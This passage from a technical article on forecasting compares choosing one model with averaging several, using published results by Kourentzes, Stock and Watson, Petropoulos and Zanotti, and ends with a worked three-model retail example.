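$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_B^2 - c\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2c\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

In the example with a correlation of 0.5, $w^*$ is 0.68 and the variance is 0.87, so perfect weights lower the variance by only 0.04 compared with equal weights.

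The forecaster has to estimate $w^*$ from past errors, which amounts to regressing B's errors on the difference between B's errors and A's. If the errors are normal and independent over time, estimating the weight from $n$ past periods multiplies the variance of the combined forecast's error by $1 + 1/(n-2)$ on average. The next table applies this to the example, and its last column uses a weight halfway between the estimate and one half.

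| Past errors | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 60 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

With $m$ models, the multiplier becomes $1 + (m-1)/(n-m)$. For ten models and 60 errors, estimating the weights raises the variance by 18%, so perfect weights would have to lower it by more than 15% to offset the increase. Highly correlated errors also make the estimated weights erratic. If the correlation in the example were 0.9, the best weights would be 1.29 for A and -0.29 for B, and estimating either weight from 12 errors would give a standard error of about 0.6.

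Kourentzes, Barrow and Petropoulos (2018), in *Another look at forecast selection and combination*, cite several studies in which estimation error explains why plain averages are often as accurate as elaborately weighted combinations. Conditions also change, so weights that were right for the validation window may be wrong later.

### Between one model and all of them

Several methods use part of the early ranking. They differ in how much of it they trust.

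| Method | What it uses | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all models | Nothing | The whole ranking |
| Dropping the worst models | Which models are at the bottom | The order of the others |
| Pooling the top group | Which models are near the top | The order within the group |
| Weights based on scores | The size of the gaps between scores | How much of each gap is luck |
| Weights shrunk towards equality | Part of each gap | The rest of the gap |
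| Recency-weighted scores | Mostly the latest errors | Most of the older evidence |
| Re-selection at each origin | Which model currently leads | The size of its lead |

Dropping the worst models matters most when some candidates are very poor. For example, the average of four forecasts, each with a variance of 1 and pairwise correlations of 0.5, has a variance of 0.63. Adding a fifth forecast with the same correlations and three times the standard deviation raises that to 1.24, while adding one whose standard deviation is 10% larger hardly changes it. Removing obvious failures therefore helps much more than deciding whether the fourth model is better than the fifth.

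Pooling goes further and keeps only the top group. Kourentzes and colleagues tested pools of the best quarter and the best half of 30 exponential smoothing models. They also proposed a rule that sets the size of the pool automatically:

1. Sort the models from the best score to the worst.
2. Calculate the increase in the score from each model to the next.
3. Add models to the pool in order until an increase is unusually large. The threshold is the upper quartile of the increases so far plus 1.5 times their interquartile range, as in a standard test for outliers.

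The researchers call the resulting groups "islands". They ranked the models by their squared errors in a 36-period validation window, weighted the pooled forecasts by the inverse of those errors, and tested them on the next 36 periods. The next table gives the mean absolute errors relative to selecting one model by AICc, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Series | Best model | All 30 | Top half | Top quarter | Islands |
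|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,020 monthly M3 series | 0.991 | 0.955 | 0.958 | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| 323 monthly inventory series | 1.016 | 1.020 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| 229 weekly series from a manufacturer | 1.009 | 1.002 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| 854 daily supermarket series | 1.019 | 1.021 | 1.007 | 0.994 | 1.005 |
| All series | 1.006 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.987 |

Pooling lowered the error by about 2% compared with using the model that did best in the validation window. Its error was always close to that of the best approach, whereas combining all 30 models was best on the M3 series and worst on two of the other sets. A plain average of all 30 had an error 4% higher than selection by AICc, probably because many of the models were poorly suited to the series.

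Pools made almost no difference when Kourentzes and colleagues used weights based on AICc. Combining all the models gave a relative error of 0.987, and the pools gave 0.986 or 0.987. These weights are proportional to $e^{-\Delta/2}$, where $\Delta$ is a model's AICc minus the lowest AICc, so weak models get almost no weight even without a separate cut-off. Suppose two models with the same number of parameters are fitted to the same 100 observations, and one has a mean squared error 10.5% higher than the other. Its AICc is then 10 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.7%. Weighting by the inverse of the mean squared error would give it 47.5%.

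Searching for the ideal pool can make forecasts worse. Kourentzes and colleagues also tried up to 50,000 subsets of the models for each series and used the plain average with the lowest past error. The overall error of this method was 1.7% higher than that of selection by AICc. With so many subsets to choose from, luck probably explained much of the chosen subset's low past error.

Shrinking the weights towards equality uses some of the evidence in the scores while allowing for luck in them. In the two-model example with 12 past errors, the ideal weight is about two-thirds of the way from the estimate to one half. The forecaster can't know this exactly, but in the table above, going halfway beats both the estimated weights and equal weights at each length.

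Recency-weighted scores multiply each past loss by $\delta^a$, where $a$ is its age in months and $\delta$ is below 1. With $\delta = 0.9$, a loss's weight halves every six to seven months. The score adapts to changing conditions but stays noisy, because even with a long history it contains only about as much information as $(1+\delta)/(1-\delta) = 19$ equally weighted independent losses.

A forecaster who re-selects a model at each forecast origin can rank the models by all past errors, only the latest ones, or a score that gives recent errors more weight. Re-selecting lets the forecaster respond when a different model becomes more accurate, but it also leads to switches caused by chance. If two models are equally good and the forecaster ranks them each month by the latest 12 differences in their losses, and those differences are independent, the top-ranked model will change in 13% of months,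 or about three times every two years. Kourentzes and colleagues point out that frequent switching can disrupt planning and make users lose confidence in the forecasts. A forecaster can switch less often by changing models only when the new leader's expected advantage outweighs the drawbacks of switching.

Another option is to change how early errors are combined into a score. *Incorporating risk preferences in forecast selection* (Kourentzes and Svetunkov, 2025) ranks models by an upper quantile of their losses, so the choice depends on how they perform on the hardest observations. On daily sales of 883 items, this did better than selection by AIC, with reported gains of 4% to 83% on a squared-error measure. The largest gain suggests that selection by AIC produced some forecasts with enormous errors. Lower quantiles worked better for tourism between Australia and China during the pandemic,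 because almost every model did badly on the hardest observations.

### Combinations when individual predictors are unstable

Stock and Watson's seven-country data are a hard test for any ranking, since predictors that beat the benchmark in 1971–84 often failed to beat it in 1985–99. Stock and Watson also combined the forecasts from all the predictors with a trimmed mean, which removes the highest and lowest forecasts each time and averages the rest. Unlike dropping the worst models, this method does not use past accuracy. The table shows mean squared errors relative to the autoregressive benchmark for forecasts two, four and eight quarters ahead in both periods.

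| Target | Combination beat the benchmark | Median relative error | Worst relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 41 of 42 cases | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Inflation by the GDP deflator | 35 of 39 | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| Growth in real GDP | 32 of 39 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Growth in industrial production | 42 of 42 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

These cases aren't independent, because the same countries and years recur at three horizons. Still, the contrast with individual predictors is large. For US output growth four quarters ahead, the term-spread model went from far better than the benchmark to far worse. The combined asset-price forecasts beat the benchmark by much less at first, but their relative error rose only from 0.76 to 1.01.

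Combining models helps less when they fail at the same time. Stock and Watson found smaller and less reliable gains when they added the same predictor to every model, such as the term spread in the models that forecast output. When that predictor stopped predicting well, averaging couldn't remove the shared error.

Stock and Watson (2004), in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, compared different ways of combining forecasts from up to 73 predictors per country. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, reacted least to the models' recent performance. This is a reason not to weight recent performance heavily, even in data where the best predictor changes.

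Aiolfi and Timmermann found persistence among both the best and the worst models and designed combinations to exploit it. Their method sorts the models into groups by past accuracy, averages the forecasts within each group, estimates weights for those averages and shrinks the weights towards equality. They formed the groups either as quartiles or with a clustering algorithm that puts models with similar records together.

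Grouping helps because the forecaster has far fewer weights to estimate. With 40 models and 60 past errors, the formula above implies that estimating a separate weight for each model would raise the error variance by 195%, compared with 5% for four groups. Grouping also suits the evidence on rankings, because a model's place in the top or bottom quarter tends to be more reliable than its exact rank. Aiolfi and Timmermann found that such combinations could improve forecasts, but Kourentzes and colleagues note that the method requires several subjective choices, including the number of groups.

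### Judging forecasts before the outcomes arrive

All the methods so far compare past forecasts with what happened. Petropoulos and Siemsen (2023), in *Forecast Selection and Representativeness*, also checked whether a new forecast resembles the history of the series, as people do when they look at a chart. The forecaster can calculate this resemblance before any of the new outcomes exist.

Suppose a shop sold 200 units in every month of last year except December, when it sold 300. One model forecasts 208 for every month of next year. Another forecasts 290 for December and 205 for every other month. In a simplified version of the method, the forecaster compares each month's forecast with sales in the same month of last year. The flat forecast differs by 15 units on average and the seasonal one by 5.4, so the seasonal forecast is more representative. The published criterion can also give less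 weight to older observations.

The online appendix to *Forecast Selection and Representativeness* tests representativeness on simulated series. Every series had a level of 100, and some also had a trend of 2 per period, a seasonal swing of 10, or both. The researchers generated 1,000 series for each noise level and length, and counted how often each criterion chose the model with the right components. Representativeness was better than both AICc and validation errors for deciding whether to include seasonality, especially with 20 observations. For deciding whether to include a trend, it was better than the other two on short series, but all three were almost equal with 80 observations.

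AICc had trouble because its penalty is large when data are scarce. Petropoulos and Siemsen derive when it prefers the seasonal model on average, ignoring estimation error. For a seasonal swing $\gamma$ that raises every second value, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $n$ observations, the condition is

$$\ln\left(1+\frac{\gamma^2}{4\sigma^2}\right) > \frac{2(n-1)}{(n-2)(n-3)}.$$

With $\gamma = 10$, AICc misses the seasonality once $\sigma$ exceeds about 14 with 20 observations, or about 31 with 80.

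The right components don't always give the best forecasts, however, because estimating them adds error. With 20 observations, a regression without the seasonal swing forecasts better than one with it once the noise level $\sigma$ exceeds about 22. The simulations go up to $\sigma = 50$, so some of the "correct" choices at high noise would have made the forecasts worse.

Representativeness also failed in the simulations without trend or seasonality. Selecting by representativeness or validation error led to a needlessly complex model more often than selecting by AICc did. The best forecast of pure noise is a flat line, which doesn't look like the past values. A structural break would cause a similar problem, because a good forecast should then differ from the old data.

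Petropoulos and Siemsen tested the representativeness criterion on 103,830 real series, from yearly to hourly, and found evidence that it can improve accuracy. They expected smaller differences between criteria on real series than in the simulations, because real patterns change. *Judgmental Selection of Forecasting Models* (2018) found that a simple combination of the models selected by people and by a statistical criterion did significantly better than either selection alone. Representativeness may therefore be most useful alongside a validation ranking.

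### Weighing a criterion by its record

A criterion such as BIC may favour a certain model too often. Petropoulos, Spiliotis and Panagiotelis (2021), in *Model combinations through revised base-rates*, measured these tendencies on a large set of reference series and used them to correct later choices:

1. For each reference series, record which model BIC selects on the early data and which model has the lowest error on the later data.
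2. Count how often each pair of selected and best model occurs.
3. For a new series, see which model BIC selects. Weight every candidate by how often it was the best one when BIC made that selection.

These are precision weights. Sensitivity weights are instead based on how often, for each candidate, BIC made this selection in series where that candidate was best. The results are then scaled to add up to 1.

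For yearly data, the candidate models had no trend, a linear trend or a damped trend. Each type had one version with additive errors, whose size doesn't depend on the level of the series, and one with multiplicative errors, which grow with it. BIC selected the model with a linear trend and multiplicative errors for 44.6% of the series, but that model was the best for only about a quarter of those. The next table gives the weights based on this selection.

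| Candidate | Precision weight | Sensitivity weight |
|---|---|---|
| No trend, additive errors | 10% | 13% |
| No trend, multiplicative errors | 6% | 12% |
| Linear trend, additive errors | 31% | 19% |
| Linear trend, multiplicative errors | 24% | 18% |
| Damped trend, additive errors | 14% | 19% |
| Damped trend, multiplicative errors | 15% | 20% |

BIC selected damped trends in just 3.6% of all yearly series, although they were best in 26%. Both sets of weights correct for this.

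The researchers tested the method on 95,434 series from three forecasting competitions. The table gives the MASE.

| | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model selected by BIC | 3.412 | 1.166 | 0.949 |
| Model with the highest precision weight | 3.490 | 1.184 | 0.985 |
| Plain average | 3.231 | 1.174 | 0.948 |
| Average with BIC weights | 3.351 | 1.152 | 0.942 |
| Average with precision weights | 3.247 | 1.147 | 0.916 |
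| Average with sensitivity weights | 3.212 | 1.155 | 0.922 |

The precision-weighted averages had errors 2% to 5% lower than selection by BIC. On yearly data, though, they were slightly less accurate than a plain average.

Choosing the single model with the highest precision weight raised the hit rate but also the average error. On the yearly and quarterly series, this rule picked models from both the best third and the worst third more often than BIC did. The base rates were more useful for spreading risk across several models than for picking the best one. Using them also requires reference series that resemble the new one, and a lot of computation, because every model has to be fitted to every reference series.

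### When to keep one model

Averaging can be a mistake if one model is much better than the others or if the others make nearly the same errors. A model that has led by a wide margin in several periods may be better used alone. In the M3 data, selection beat a plain average more reliably on series with stable rankings.

Computing costs are another reason to use a single model. *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025) compared single models with averages of two to five models on Walmart's daily sales from the M5 competition and weekly retail sales from the VN1 competition. Each model learned from all the series in a dataset at once. The errors in the table are scaled RMSEs.

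| | Walmart: error | Walmart: hours | VN1: error | VN1: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate single model | 0.739 | 4.3 | 1.554 | 0.3 |
| Average of the two most accurate | 0.741 | 16.6 | 1.478 | 0.6 |
| Average of the five most accurate | 0.748 | 30.6 | 1.550 | 8.0 |
| Average of the two fastest | 0.798 | 6.1 | 5.694 | 0.2 |
| Average of the five fastest | 0.750 | 21.1 | 3.664 | 1.0 |

On the Walmart data, no average of models had a lower error than XGBoost alone. The two-model average combined XGBoost with LightGBM and took almost four times as long as XGBoost alone. Both models use gradient boosting, and they were almost equally accurate. By the two-forecast formula, averaging them would reduce the error unless their errors had a correlation of about 0.96 or more, which is plausible for such similar models. On the VN1 data, the two most accurate models were neural networks with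 different designs, and averaging them reduced the error by 5%.

Zanotti concludes that ensembles consistently improve accuracy, but the Walmart results support this only for probabilistic forecasts, where the best average's loss was 2% lower than XGBoost's. The study chose the top models by their test-period errors, which favours both the best single model and the averages built from top models. A retailer would have to choose models using earlier data and might not pick XGBoost.

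For a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimates that the averages would cost a mean of about $2.25 million in computing if the retailer retrained the models every week, more than three times as much as a single model. Without retraining, the cost would fall to about $500,000, and point forecasts on the Walmart data would lose less than 2% of their accuracy. This assumes that demand patterns stay fairly stable. A single model is also easier to maintain and to explain to the people who use its forecasts.

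### A choice among three close models

Suppose a shop has 36 one-month-ahead validation errors from three unbiased models. Model A is exponential smoothing, B is an ARIMA model and C is a machine-learning regression. Their mean squared errors are 100, 104 and 109. The correlation between the models' errors is 0.95 for A and B, 0.6 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C.

The ranking is weak evidence. If the errors are normal and independent from month to month, A's lead over B has a standard error of about 11 and its lead over C has one of about 28, so both leads are less than half a standard error. The shop therefore also looks at the possible averages.

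| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| A alone | 100.0 |
| Average of A and B | 99.4 |
| Average of A and C | 83.6 |
| Average of B and C | 85.2 |
| Average of all three | 84.4 |

C ranks last but is the best partner for A, because its errors differ most from A's. The ranking of single models doesn't show which models combine well. The best possible weights for A and C, 55% and 45%, would lower the error only from 83.6 to 83.3, while estimating them would add about 2.5, so the shop should use equal weights.

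The correlation of 0.6 is also an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.11. If the true correlation were 0.8, the average of A and C would still have an error of only 94, and A alone would be better only if the correlation exceeded about 0.91. If C is too expensive to run, the shop can use A alone, since averaging it with B gains almost nothing.

If the shop averages A and C, it can update their errors every month without changing the forecast each time the leader changes. With A's mean squared error at 100 and a correlation of 0.6 between the two models' errors, the average is more accurate than A alone as long as C's mean squared error stays below about 152.
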